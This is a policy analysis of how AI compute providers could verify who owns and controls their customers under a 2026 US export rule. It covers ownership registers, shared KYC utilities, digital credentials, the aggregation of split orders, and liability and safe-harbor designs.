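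A separate FinCEN rule still requires banks to ask their business customers who owns them. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changing how often banks must ask and what they must find out about owners' immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). A customer's bank may therefore know who owns the company, but it has no general permission to tell the compute provider.

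### The British register

Since 2016, Britain has published the names of people with "significant control" over its companies, roughly those who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes or can appoint most of the directors. Anyone can search the register for free or download all of it, so a provider in Johor can look up a London customer in a minute. The public can see the month and year of an owner's birth but not the full date or the home address.

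For most of the history of the UK company register, nobody checked what companies filed with Companies House, the office that runs it. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed Vince Cable, then business secretary, as a director and shareholder without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to expose the lack of checks. In 2018 he became the first person convicted of filing false information with Companies House.

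Since November 18, 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, either online with a document such as a passport or through an approved agent. Existing directors had until their company's next annual filing, due by about November 2026 at the latest. Companies House expected to check six to seven million people. Brewer's trick should no longer work. But Companies House confirms only that the named owner exists and is the person filing, not that she owns the company for herself, so a paid stand-in with a real passport will pass.

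### The European registers

A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their ownership registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, and Luxembourg, the Netherlands and others closed their registers within days. Since then, people have usually had to show a "legitimate interest" for access, a term each country interpreted in its own way.

An EU directive adopted in 2024 set common rules for access to company ownership registers, which member countries were supposed to apply by July 10, 2026. Those with a legitimate interest include journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering, and anyone likely to do business with a company who wants to make sure the deal has no link to money laundering or the crimes behind it. A compute provider might use this last category to look up a new customer in Dublin or Luxembourg. But it would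 have to say that its concern was money laundering, and renting chips to a Chinese subsidiary in breach of American export rules does not obviously qualify. Registers have 12 working days to answer a first request, which is acceptable for a six-month contract but too slow for a customer who wants a server immediately.

### How accurate the entries are

The campaign group Global Witness analyzed the British data in 2018, before the identity checks began. It found about 4,000 owners listed as under the age of two, and five people who together controlled more than 6,000 companies. Some of the ages were surely typing errors, but they show that entries were accepted without a plausibility check. The five people are more worrying, because they averaged more than 1,200 companies each, too many for anyone to run, and were probably lending their names to the real owners.

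Britain's separate register of foreign companies that own land is a closer comparison for compute, because many doubtful customers will be foreign shell companies. In 2023, researchers at the London School of Economics and Warwick University found that the public could not see the real owner of about 71 percent of the roughly 150,000 properties covered. Most of the gaps came from the government's design of the scheme, which kept the details of trusts private, for example, so better enforcement would not have closed them. Far fewer came from companies breaking the law.

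Transparency International reported in 2021 that about 80 percent of private investment funds in Luxembourg had declared no owner. Investors in a fund often hold less than 25 percent each, so this may well have been legal.

These figures count missing or absurd entries. Providers would most like to know how many plausible entries are false, but nobody has a good estimate, because that would require investigating a random sample of companies whose entries raise no suspicion. The identity checks are also too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

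Even if the entries for honest companies were good, a clean entry would do little to rule out a barred customer. In the earlier example, ten of 500 large customers are barred. Suppose that 90 percent of the lawful customers have an entry with a clear owner outside China, and that seven of the barred customers do too because they have paid someone to be that owner. The provider would then see 448 clean entries, of which seven, or 1.6 percent, would belong to barred customers, compared with 2 percent of all customers.

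The search is more useful for the customers without a clean entry. There would be 52 of them, and three, or about 6 percent, would be barred. A provider could reasonably spend its time on those 52, but it would be a mistake to stop watching the other 448.

### Foreign shells, stand-ins and control on the side

The American, British and European registers don't help with the Singapore company that wants 1,000 chips in Johor. Singapore has a central register of the people who control its companies, but only public agencies can search it. Since June 2025 the public has been able to see when a director or shareholder is a nominee, meaning someone who acts on another's instructions, but only the authorities are told whose. The provider could therefore learn that the customer's only director is a nominee, but not who instructs him. The customer's shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands,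 which collects owners' names but has not opened them to general search.

The name that the provider needs may thus be in two government files that it can't open. BIS could ask Singapore for it, which is a better reason for a government office to check ownership than anything in the American register. The name might still be false. If the ownership trail led to China, the provider might have trouble following it further, since some Chinese company databases have restricted foreign users in recent years.

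Registers' reporting thresholds leave another gap. In an example that BIS published with the Affiliates Rule, one listed company owns 35 percent of a customer and another owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, which triggers the restrictions, but the 15 percent stake is below the 25 percent at which most registers begin to record owners. Some countries also publish lists of direct shareholders, which would show the second company unless it held its stake through a shell. Four front companies with 24 percent each could own nearly all of a customer without any reaching the threshold.

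Control without ownership is harder still to detect, and the Treasury has been penalizing firms that overlook it. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three cases from 2025. In the largest, the venture capital firm GVA Capital received a penalty of almost $216 million for managing money for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian billionaire. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC decided that the opinion was wrong and that GVA's managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov still had an interest. IPI Partners, a private equity firm, paid about $11.5 million over money from Kerimov, although it too had legal advice, as well as written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions.

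In March 2026 OFAC told companies, in guidance on sham transactions, to look past legal formalities. The warning signs it listed include transfers to relatives, transfers close to the date of a sanction, and complex structures with no evident purpose. An ownership register would show few of these, although one with dated records of past owners, like Britain's, would show a sudden transfer. When Megaspeed's chief executive transferred her stake, a register could have given the date and the new owner's name, but not whether she still made the decisions.

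A compute provider may know better than any registrar who controls a customer, because its sales staff know who negotiated the contract and who has to be consulted before the customer signs. A Hangzhou manager joining every call about a supposedly Singaporean order is better evidence of control than a registry form. After the Kerimov cases, a provider would also be unwise to rely on a clean register entry when its own staff knew otherwise.

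In its FAQs on the Affiliates Rule, BIS pointed companies to private screening services for complicated cases, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. These services combine registers, court records and news, which saves a good deal of work. But where the registers are closed or false, the services mostly have the same gaps.

### Privacy

The 2022 court case began when a Luxembourg company and a businessman asked the register to hide their details. The businessman argued that publication exposed him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious intrusion into private life, but held that letting anyone see the owners' details went further than strictly necessary. A potentially unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, and the owner could not control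 what they did with the data.

Most company owners have done nothing wrong, and some have good reasons to keep their ownership private, such as an abusive former spouse or a hostile government at home. American opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act also objected to the cost to small firms and the danger of keeping millions of ID numbers in one federal database. The second concern is fair, since the government's own background-check files have been stolen.

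Closing a register to the public shuts out people who find mistakes that officials miss. Global Witness could count the toddlers listed as company owners only because Britain let anyone download the data. For companies, Britain's compromise of publishing names but hiding addresses and exact birth dates seems better than closing the register, though it would not have helped the Luxembourg businessman.

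Compute providers, however, only need to look up a few hundred large customers, all of whom want to buy compute from them, so they don't need an open register. Under the American rule, a bank may search the register only with the customer's consent. A provider above the November threshold could likewise make consent a condition of the contract, and an honest customer that spends $17 million a year on chips would lose little by agreeing. The customer might then be able to use company identifiers and digital credentials to show the result to its next provider.

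Consent would settle most of the privacy objection, but the most important registers would have to accept it as grounds for disclosure. Singapore would have to show a Malaysian data center an owner's name that only Singaporean officials can now see. The British Virgin Islands would have to do the same for a shareholding company whose owner may have registered it there to keep their name private.

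## Can providers share one check, or customers carry their own proof?

A company that rents chips from four providers may have to show each of them the same incorporation papers, directors' passports and ownership chart. Companies with several banks have had this problem for decades. One remedy is a shared utility, which collects and checks a customer's file once so that many firms can use it. Another is a reusable credential, a digitally signed proof that the customer keeps and any firm can verify. Banks have tried several utilities, with mixed results. Credentials for companies are newer, and few firms use them yet.

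### The registries that lasted

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, opened a registry in 2014 for banks that hold accounts with one another and must therefore check one another. According to Swift's *KYC Registry* page, a bank fills in a standard form and uploads its documents, Swift's staff check them, and the bank decides which other institutions may see its records. Contributing is free, and readers pay a standard fee for each set of records. Swift's *KYC Registry Info sheet* (2026) lists more than 8,000 institutions in over 200 territories and says the data cover up to 90 percent of what a bank needs for these checks.

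That percentage is marketing, but the membership is impressive. It probably helps that members both supply information and read each other's, so a bank that fills in the form saves work for itself and its partners. Compute customers don't check each other, so providers would have to persuade or oblige them to take part. Language would also be a difficulty, because the documents that matter most for the November rule may well be in Chinese. Swift validates documents in English, French, Spanish and Dutch. It publishes documents in other languages unvalidated and checks only the English translation, if there is one.

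An amendment to India's money laundering law requires financial firms to upload their customers' records to a central registry run by a company called CERSAI, and other firms can retrieve them. The registry opened for individuals in July 2016 and took in companies later, according to CERSAI's *Central KYC Records Registry* (2021). *Central KYC 2.0* (Gupta, 2026) puts individual registrations at about 1.03 billion by the end of 2025.

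A record cost about ₹1 to upload, download or update when the registry opened, while a fresh check on paper cost a firm ₹20 to ₹35. CERSAI is now rebuilding the system under a ₹1.61 billion contract. If each reused check saves ₹19 to ₹34, the rebuild would pay for itself after 47 to 85 million of them, excluding running costs. That is fewer than one reused check for every twelve people on file. Banks and insurers were due to start using the new version around August 2026. The Paypers' *India to reportedly launch common KYC system for banks and insurers* reports that a firm will need only the customer's consent to retrieve the data.

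A shared file also passes its errors to the firms that use it. In April 2026, CERSAI's *CKYC circular on Modification of Customer Information (Mobile Number)* (2026) warned that some firms had been changing customers' registered phone numbers without their consent, which it said facilitated identity fraud. The new system asks for consent by one-time password, so whoever controls the registered number may be able to approve a retrieval. India's central bank, RBI (2025), proposed in a draft amendment to its rules that the firm that last uploaded or updated a record be responsible for verifying the customer's identity or address. That would show whom to blame for an error, but it might also discourage firms from correcting records they could leave alone.

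Privacy law also lags behind the registry. Gupta notes that India will not enforce its 2023 data protection act until May 2027, months after firms begin using the new system. Business Today's *Significant challenges remain in building a secure CKYC* reports that customers will be able to check their status and receive alerts when a firm opens their file, a sensible protection for any shared file.

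### The ones that closed

Six of the largest Nordic banks founded a joint company in 2019 to do for business customers what India does for individuals. Because the banks were competitors, they first needed clearance under EU merger rules, which the European Commission granted that June in *Case M.8934* (2019). Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019) announced a first launch planned for 2020, for large and medium-sized Nordic companies.

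The company, soon renamed Invidem, collected data from company registers, stock exchanges and the customers themselves, verified it and sold it to banks. BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage* gives the first half of 2021 as the new launch target. The owners had agreed on a common standard, which most such projects never manage, but each country and each bank still worded its questions differently. In The Paypers' *Advancing modern financial crime prevention with KYC utilities*, an Invidem representative blamed countries' different interpretations of the rules and dependencies between parts of the work that nobody noticed until late. Constantinovici (2022), in *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*, dates Invidem's first outside customer to April 2022.

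Invidem has since closed. RegTech Analyst's *Breaking the deadlock in AML collaboration* attributes the failure to "governance disputes" but gives no details. The article draws on Consilient, which sells a different way for banks to cooperate, so the explanation is plausible but weakly supported.

In November 2018, Singapore's financial regulator stopped work on a shared customer-verification database that it had spent months designing with the country's banks and the companies' registry. Its managing director, Ravi Menon, said in The Edge Markets' *MAS aborts shared 'know your customer' project* that "the economics did not work out" because the system would have cost more than it saved the banks. The Association of Banks in Singapore, in its *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*, called it challenging and expensive to bring different banks together and to build one solution for every kind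 of client, and suggested starting smaller. Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project* reports that the participants' differing needs made the project longer and more complicated than its sponsors had expected.

| Utility | Who took part | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift KYC Registry | Over 8,000 institutions | Free to contribute, fee to read | Running |
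| India's central registry | Financial firms, by law; about 1.03 billion people on file | About ₹1 a record at launch; ₹1.61 billion rebuild | Running, being rebuilt |
| Invidem | Six owner banks, first outside client in 2022 | Sold files to banks; about 40 staff | Closed |
| Singapore's project | Banks, regulator, companies' registry | Would have cost more than it saved | Abandoned in 2018 |

Commercial versions did little better. A-Team Insight's *Refinitiv Withdraws KYC as a Service Solution* reports that the data company Refinitiv dropped its service, apparently for lack of customers, about a month after Bloomberg dropped a similar one. Dutch banks pooled their transaction monitoring, but RegTech Analyst says they wound the scheme down after struggling with new EU data rules.

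### Would a utility pay for itself in compute?

The Singapore banks wished they had started with a narrow segment, and large compute customers are one. But a narrow segment has few duplicate checks to eliminate. Suppose 500 large customers each rent from two providers and a check costs $3,000, the price assumed earlier for a light review. A utility would save 500 checks, or $1.5 million a year. Invidem had about 40 staff, who would cost $6 million a year at $150,000 each. Even if every customer rented from four providers, the utility would save only $4.5 million.

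The result reverses if the checks are thorough, because at $54,000 for a full review, avoiding 500 duplicates saves $27 million. A utility for compute therefore makes sense only if the rules require a thorough review of each customer and specify what a complete file contains. The November rule does neither. BIS asks for "robust due diligence" and leaves companies to interpret it, so two careful providers could reasonably want different files, as the Nordic banks did.

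### How a customer would carry its own proof

A credential removes the central company. Suppose a pharmaceutical company in Osaka wants to show providers who it is.

1. **Issue.** An issuer that the providers trust checks the company's registration, its parent and the person applying. It writes the results into a digital file and signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the issuer holds. The file also contains the company's own public key, which matches a private key in the company's digital wallet.
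2. **Presentation.** The provider asks for certain facts and sends a random number. The company's wallet returns the credential and signs the random number with the company's private key. A thief who had copied the credential but not the key could not do this.
3. **Verification.** The provider uses the issuer's published key to confirm that nobody has altered the file. It also checks the company's signature on the random number, the expiry date, and whether the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. This takes less than a second and nobody has to phone the issuer.
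4. **Revocation.** The issuer publishes a long string of ones and zeros with one position for each credential, and changes the digit if it withdraws that credential. The provider downloads the whole string and looks up the position. A list for 131,072 credentials takes up only 16 kilobytes, and the issuer can't tell which customer the provider was looking up.

Checking for revocation is the most useful step for compute because a provider can repeat it every day with almost no effort, whereas a person can review a file once a year at best. But the check depends on the issuer learning that something has changed. If a Hangzhou group buys the Osaka company in March and neither tells the issuer, the credential stays valid until the next renewal.

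### The identifiers and wallets that exist

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organization. Governments promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators couldn't work out which companies owed money to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. A Swiss foundation, GLEIF, oversees the organizations that issue the codes. Nearly three million companies have one. A code usually costs less than $100 a year, and anyone can search the records for free.

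An LEI record lists the company's headquarters and any parent at the top of its group, which are the facts the November rule depends on. But "parent" here means a company that includes the customer in its consolidated accounts. The Singapore company that wants 1,000 chips could say that its shareholder in the British Virgin Islands doesn't prepare such accounts, and its record would then name no parent. The issuer checks the company's answers against public registers and documents, so it can't find an owner who appears in neither. Many companies also let the yearly renewal lapse.

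An LEI is public, so anyone can quote someone else's. GLEIF therefore launched a digital version, the vLEI, in 2022. GLEIF authorizes issuers, an issuer gives a company its credential, and the company can then issue credentials to its staff by role. A provider could use these credentials to confirm that the person ordering 800 chips for the Osaka company is authorized to act for it, which a register search can't show. Only a few issuers offer the vLEI, and most companies with an LEI don't have one.

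The most ambitious scheme for individuals is a 2024 EU regulation that requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. Large private firms that must use strong user authentication, including some in digital infrastructure, have about another year before they must accept it. Residents don't have to use the wallet, and it does little for customers outside the EU. It would suit small accounts best. A hacker can buy a scan of a stolen passport, but would need the victim's phone and unlocking code to present the victim's wallet.

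The European Commission proposed a matching wallet for companies in November 2025. A company could use it to identify itself, sign contracts and share verified documents, and public bodies would have to accept it. The proposal doesn't seem to have become law yet. If it becomes law, a data center in Dublin could get a customer's official registration details directly from the customer.

American policy has changed less. In the summer of 2025, NIST revised its Digital Identity Guidelines, replacing a version from 2017. The new version covers user-controlled wallets and calls for defenses against faked video in remote identity checks. The guidelines bind only federal agencies and cover people, not companies. But private firms often use the guidelines' assurance levels, and GLEIF's rules require vLEI issuers to verify a company's representatives at the second of the three levels.

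### Showing less

A provider that receives a whole ownership file has to protect it. Selective disclosure lets the customer reveal some facts from a credential and hide the rest, while the provider can still verify the issuer's signature. In the common method, the issuer combines each fact with a random string and computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original. It signs only the list of fingerprints. To reveal its country, the customer sends the word "Japan" with its random string, and the provider recomputes the fingerprint and finds it on the signed list. If the issuer hashed the country without a random string, a provider could uncover a hidden country by hashing the names of all 200 or so countries and looking for a match.

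The issuer can also include an answer instead of the underlying data, such as "no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country: true". A provider that accepts this doesn't need the owners' names, birth dates or home addresses, which were the hardest data to defend on privacy grounds. But it also can't notice when an owner's name is familiar. The issuer should therefore keep the full file for investigators, and the provider should still be able to request more when a customer's behavior doesn't fit its credential.

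None of this proves what the customer intends. The intermediary that rented Amazon's chips for Shenzhen University was presumably a real company and could have held a valid credential in its own name. So could a stand-in owner with a real passport. A credential makes it harder for customers to lie about who they are, but they may still be ordering for someone else.

### Adding up one customer's orders

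Nobody seems to have published a full design for a shared utility or a reusable credential for AI compute customers. Egan and Heim came closest by suggesting that providers might match customer lists cryptographically. Allison and Triolo's plan also partly resembles a credential, because cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had notified its own government.

The strongest reason to build a shared check is that it could connect separate orders from the same customer. If a company rents 500 H200s from one provider in Johor and 500 from another in Jakarta, each order is below the November threshold of about 760, but together they exceed it, and neither provider can see the other's contract. If both had to report the customer's identifier and chip count to a common clearing office, the office could add up the orders and tell each provider only whether the total was over the limit.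 BIS would also have to decide whether orders at unrelated providers count together, since its rule adds up only linked data centers.

The clearing office wouldn't need a list of names. An organization with a secret key could turn each customer's LEI into a code that nobody without the key can reproduce. Hashing the LEIs alone would not be enough, because they are public and a laptop could hash all three million in seconds. The office could add up chips by code and ask the key holder for a name only when a total passed the limit. Providers would not learn who their rivals' customers were, which would also ease the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim raised.

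A compute scheme would have to require a stable identifier that links a customer's rentals, and should do so only for customers renting on a large scale. Designers of identity wallets mostly want to prevent such linking. The EU regulation calls for techniques that keep separate uses of a wallet from being linked when a service doesn't need to know who the user is, which is right for someone proving their age to a website.

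Banks' experience suggests that firms won't link their customers' records unprompted. *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, found that 44 of 50 jurisdictions had a public-private partnership or planned one, but that sharing between private firms was still developing in most places. GCFFC's *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime* (2022) surveyed 15 platforms in seven countries that firms use to share information, with functions ranging from messaging to joint investigations.

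After Singapore abandoned its shared database, it opened a platform called COSMIC in 2024, on which six large banks can exchange information about customers who show signs of serious crime, including the financing of weapons proliferation. COSMIC involves far less data than the old project because banks share only when they have a reason for concern. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* describes the sharing as voluntary and quotes a lawyer who doubts that the platform will help much with cross-border cases. That doubt matters for compute providers because a customer with orders in Johor and Jakarta is a cross-border case.

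A customer can also split its orders between front companies rather than between providers. Two fronts with different stand-in owners would have two LEIs, and the clearing office would see two unrelated customers with 500 chips each. The office could group them if they reported their shared parent honestly, but front companies are set up to hide that link. The providers might have better clues, such as the same engineers logging in to both accounts or the same bank account paying both bills. Comparing those clues would mean sharing much more than an identifier and a number of chips, so a platform like COSMIC, which is limited to customers who have already raised suspicion, seems a better place for it than a register of all customers.

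## Who is liable when a provider relies on someone else's check?

A shared utility or a signed credential saves a provider work only if the provider can act on the result without repeating the check. That depends largely on who is liable when the result is wrong. Suppose a registrar certifies that the Singapore company that wants 1,000 chips has no Chinese parent. The provider in Johor accepts the certificate, and a year later investigators find that a Hangzhou group owns the company. Lawmakers could make the provider, the registrar, or both subject to fines. American banking law sometimes shifts responsibility to the firm that did the check, while international standards leave it with the firm that relied on the check.

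### American banks can pass the risk on

Since 2003, US rules have let a bank rely on another financial institution, including a sister company, for any part of its customer identification program. The customer must have a relationship with the other firm too. The current text, in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, sets three conditions:

- the reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances;
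- a federal financial regulator must supervise the other firm, which must also be subject to the rules on anti-money-laundering programs;
- the other firm must sign a contract to certify every year that it has such a program and will carry out the agreed checks.

The U.S. Treasury addressed liability in the explanation it published with the regulation, not in the regulation itself. A bank that meets all the conditions is not responsible if the other firm does the job badly, but a bank that misses any of them remains solely responsible.

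Banks had asked to rely on other firms' customer checks because one customer might hold a credit card, a mortgage and a brokerage account with three companies in the same group, and each company would have to check the same person. Now the bank can accept the broker's check. If the broker never looked at the customer's passport, the broker's own regulator can punish it. The duty therefore moves to another firm that regulators can inspect.

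A bank can have a car dealer identify people who take out car loans, but the dealer then acts as the bank's agent, and the bank is responsible for the dealer's mistakes. A private registrar that no federal regulator supervises would likewise act as the compute provider's agent, and the provider would be responsible for the registrar's mistakes, however good its checks were.

Compute providers couldn't copy the bank rule as it stands. No US rule requires them to have an identification program, so there is no supervised firm for them to rely on. Congress or BIS would first have to license registrars, or regulate some providers so that others could rely on their checks. The bank rule also covers only identification, so a bank that relies on a broker to identify a customer must still monitor the account and report suspicious payments itself.

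### International and EU rules leave the risk where it was

Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lets countries allow firms to rely on another firm's customer checks, but "ultimate responsibility" stays with the firm that relies. That firm must obtain the customer's information immediately, be able to get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised. It can rely on the other firm to identify the customer and its owners and to establish why the customer wants the account, but it must do the later monitoring itself.

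The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) follows the same approach. It applies from July 10, 2027, and binds firms directly, whereas earlier EU directives left each country to write its own law. Its article *General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* allows reliance on firms outside the EU if they apply equivalent checks under comparable supervision. Another article, *Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024), requires the relying firm to make sure it can get the supporting documents on request, including those on the customer's owners.

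The EU treats a hired contractor differently from an independent firm. According to *Outsourcing* (2024), a contractor counts as part of the firm that hired it, and the firm must notify its supervisor before the contractor starts work. The firm can't outsource some decisions, such as what risk rating to give a customer or whether to accept the customer.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must explain how two firms share responsibility when one relies on the other's customer checks. Its *Guidelines on reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) are due by July 10, 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, so firms that sign reliance contracts before then may have to guess how responsibility will be divided.

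A firm that stays responsible for a check done by someone else has good reason to choose a careful partner. It also has reason to repeat the check, since it is liable for any mistake. This may be part of why shared utilities saved European banks less than they hoped. Banks that used Invidem, for example, remained responsible under the older EU rules.

| Arrangement | Who does the check | Who answers to the regulator if it was bad |
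|---|---|---|
| US bank relying on another firm | Supervised financial firm | That firm, if the bank met every condition |
| US bank using an agent | Car dealer or mortgage broker | Bank |
| FATF and EU reliance | Supervised firm | Firm that relied |
| EU outsourcing | Contractor | Firm that hired it |
| 2024 cloud proposal, American reseller | Reseller, perhaps using its supplier's procedures | Reseller |
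| 2024 cloud proposal, foreign reseller | Reseller | American provider |

### Resellers in the 2024 proposal

Under BIS's 2024 identity-check proposal, an American reseller that adopted its supplier's program would still have had to verify its own foreign customers and would have been liable for mistakes.

A foreign reseller would also have done its own checks, but Commerce can't easily fine a company in another country, so BIS aimed the penalties at the American supplier. One clause made it a violation to keep dealing with a foreign reseller that had no working program, and it didn't mention what the supplier knew. The supplier had 30 days to end the relationship if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem, or if keeping the reseller otherwise raised the risk of misuse, regardless of what the supplier knew. A supplier could arguably have broken the rule before it learned that anything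 was wrong.

BIS was more lenient about reports of large training runs. A provider had to make "all reasonable efforts" to see that its foreign resellers reported them. If it found evidence that a reseller had not, it had to notify the reseller, ask for written proof of compliance and, if the problem continued, suspend service until it received adequate assurances. A provider that followed these steps and was deceived would have had a defense. But it would have had little reason to look for evidence, since it had to take these steps only if it found some.

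### An exemption in place of identity checks

The exemption for providers with an approved abuse-deterrence program worked differently because it removed the duty to identify customers. An exempt provider that rented a server to a hacker under a false name would not have broken the identification rule. Commerce would in effect have accepted that risk in exchange for better security. In deciding whether to grant an exemption, it would have considered whether the provider took part in a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing and voluntarily gave forensic information to the police.

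The exemption didn't cover training reports or the penalties for missing them. A report had to include the foreign customer's name, address and beneficial owners, so an exempt provider would still have needed that information about anyone training a large model. Commerce could also revoke an exemption at any time, so a cautious provider would have kept its identity checks ready.

### What the November rule leaves unclear

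In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions no safe harbor for a company that relies on someone else's check. The knowledge standard gives some protection. If the provider in Johor holds a credible certificate and has seen nothing to contradict it, BIS would struggle to show that the provider knew about the Hangzhou group. But the summary doesn't define "robust due diligence", so the provider can't be sure in advance that a certificate will be enough.

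BIS places the duty to get a license after a change of use on the data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer". One company may own the chips, another may run them, and a third may sign up the customers, so each could assume another had asked about the customer's parent company. They can agree by contract who will ask and who will pay if something goes wrong, but BIS can still pursue whichever of them it thinks broke the rule.

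### What a safe harbor does to a provider's incentives

The design of a safe harbor determines whether a provider that holds a certificate has any reason to investigate the customer further. Suppose the Singapore order is priced at $11 million and would earn the provider $2.2 million in profit, and that 2 percent of such customers are barred. Investigators discover one barred customer in four, and the fine is twice the contract price, or $22 million. For $3,000, the provider could review the customer's payments, logins and owners, which would expose half of the barred customers.

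Turning those customers away would cost an average of $22,000 in profit per order (1 percent of $2.2 million), bringing the total cost of the review to $25,000. The review therefore saves money only if it reduces the expected fine by more than $25,000.

| Rule | Expected fine without the review | Expected fine with it | Provider's gain from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for every barred customer | $110,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 |
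| Full protection | $0 | $0 | −$25,000 |
| Protected unless it ignored a sign it had noticed | $0 | $0 | −$25,000 |
| Protected unless it ignored or failed to look for a sign the review would show | $55,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Presumed blameless; government rebuts this in one in ten cases where the provider didn't look | $11,000 | $0 | −$14,000 |

The probabilities and the profit are guesses, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them.

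A provider with full protection from liability loses money by investigating further, so the registrar has to do all the careful checking. If customers choose and pay the registrar, the one that asks the fewest questions will attract the most business. Fines alone won't fix this, because a registrar that sold 500 certificates a year at $5,000 each would take in $2.5 million and could not pay a $22 million fine. It would need insurance, or a license valuable enough to fear losing. Full protection is safest for facts that only the registrar could check, such as whether a passport is genuine.

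The law could protect a provider that relies on someone else's check unless the provider ignored a red flag. American banks have a similar rule for identity documents. The Treasury explained that a bank needn't find out whether a driver's license or passport was validly issued, but must take obvious signs of fraud into account.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a cloud or hosting company isn't liable for pirated files its users store if it doesn't know about them, isn't aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and removes them quickly once it learns of them. The law doesn't require hosts to monitor for piracy. When Viacom sued YouTube, there was evidence that YouTube employees believed most of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that this general awareness was not enough to cost YouTube its protection,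 and that it had to know about specific clips.

If compute law copied that approach, a provider could know that some of its Singapore customers were probably fronts and keep its protection as long as it didn't find out which. As the table shows, if only the signs a provider noticed count against it, it is better off not looking. If the signs in records it should have reviewed also count, it has as much reason to look as a provider with no protection, and a careful provider faces no expected fine. BIS already forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding warning signs, but a safe harbor should also list the records a provider must review, such as logins and payments. Otherwise a provider could keep its protection by not buying software that shows where its customers log in from.

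**A presumption the government can rebut** would work like E-Verify's protection for employers, with the government having to prove that the provider knew. For the review to pay for itself in the example, the government would have to win nearly one in four cases against providers that hadn't looked. That would be hard when the evidence is on a server in Malaysia and the witnesses work for the provider. Foreign providers, which the November rule mainly covers, would therefore gain the most from carelessness. Removing the presumption from any provider that can't produce its records would help, because missing evidence would then count against the provider.

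BIS also puts the burden of proof on companies by presuming that certain advanced chips made by contract manufacturers are restricted data center chips. Under a January 2025 rule, a manufacturer could in some cases overcome this presumption by relying on an approved packaging company's statement that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed these options for some chip designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A similar rule for compute might presume that a customer with hidden owners has a Chinese parent until it proves otherwise. This would give the provider a strong reason to ask about ownership, but an honest company owned through the British Virgin Islands would have to prove that it has no Chinese parent.

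### Protection for filing a report

A safe harbor protects a provider from government enforcement, but a provider that reports a customer also needs protection from that customer, who may sue for defamation or breach of confidence.

In 1992 Congress protected banks from liability for reporting a possible crime, or for not telling the customer about the report, even if they had promised confidentiality in a contract. Courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Boston held that the law had no such requirement and rejected a suit against Banco Popular de Puerto Rico by a customer who was arrested after the bank reported him, although prosecutors had dropped the case. The protection covers only the report, so a customer can still sue over a closed account.

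Cloud companies have narrower protection. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customers' records to US government agencies. Exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten someone's life. Customers can sue for at least $1,000 if a provider unlawfully gives away their records. An American provider could therefore break the law by reporting a suspicious customer to BIS.

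Congress solved this problem for reports of child sexual abuse material by adding an exception to the 1986 act and protecting providers from lawsuits over the reports, unless the provider acted with malice or recklessness. This would be a better model for compute than the bank law, because a provider with total immunity has no legal reason to avoid reporting innocent customers. The choice between limited and total immunity matters little for reports that every provider must file above a fixed number of chips, since filing them requires no judgment.

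The 2024 proposal would have given providers some implicit legal protection. It was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects anyone who acts in good faith under its regulations from liability in US courts. The Export Control Reform Act, on which BIS based the November rule, appears to have no equivalent clause.

An American statute would not stop a customer from suing the provider in Malaysia or Singapore. Foreign operators may find it more useful to have a contract term in which the customer agrees to such reports, though some countries' data protection laws could limit it. An American provider could also use such a term to show consent under the 1986 act.

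### Would providers refuse lawful customers without a safe harbor?

Supporters of safe harbors argue that a provider facing heavy fines will turn away anyone who looks unusual. Banking offers limited evidence for this. Banks had legal protection for their reports starting in 1992 and for relying on others' checks starting in 2003, but Merchants Bank of California still closed the accounts of Somali money transfer companies in 2015. Its regulator had faulted its controls in general, which neither protection covered. The case suggests that narrow safe harbors don't prevent this kind of refusal, but it doesn't show whether broader ones would.

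The argument depends heavily on the size of the customer. In the Singapore example, a provider that was liable for every barred customer would still accept the order unless it thought the customer was at least 40 percent likely to be barred, the point at which the expected fine equals the $2.2 million profit. Ordinary doubts about a start-up would imply a much lower probability.

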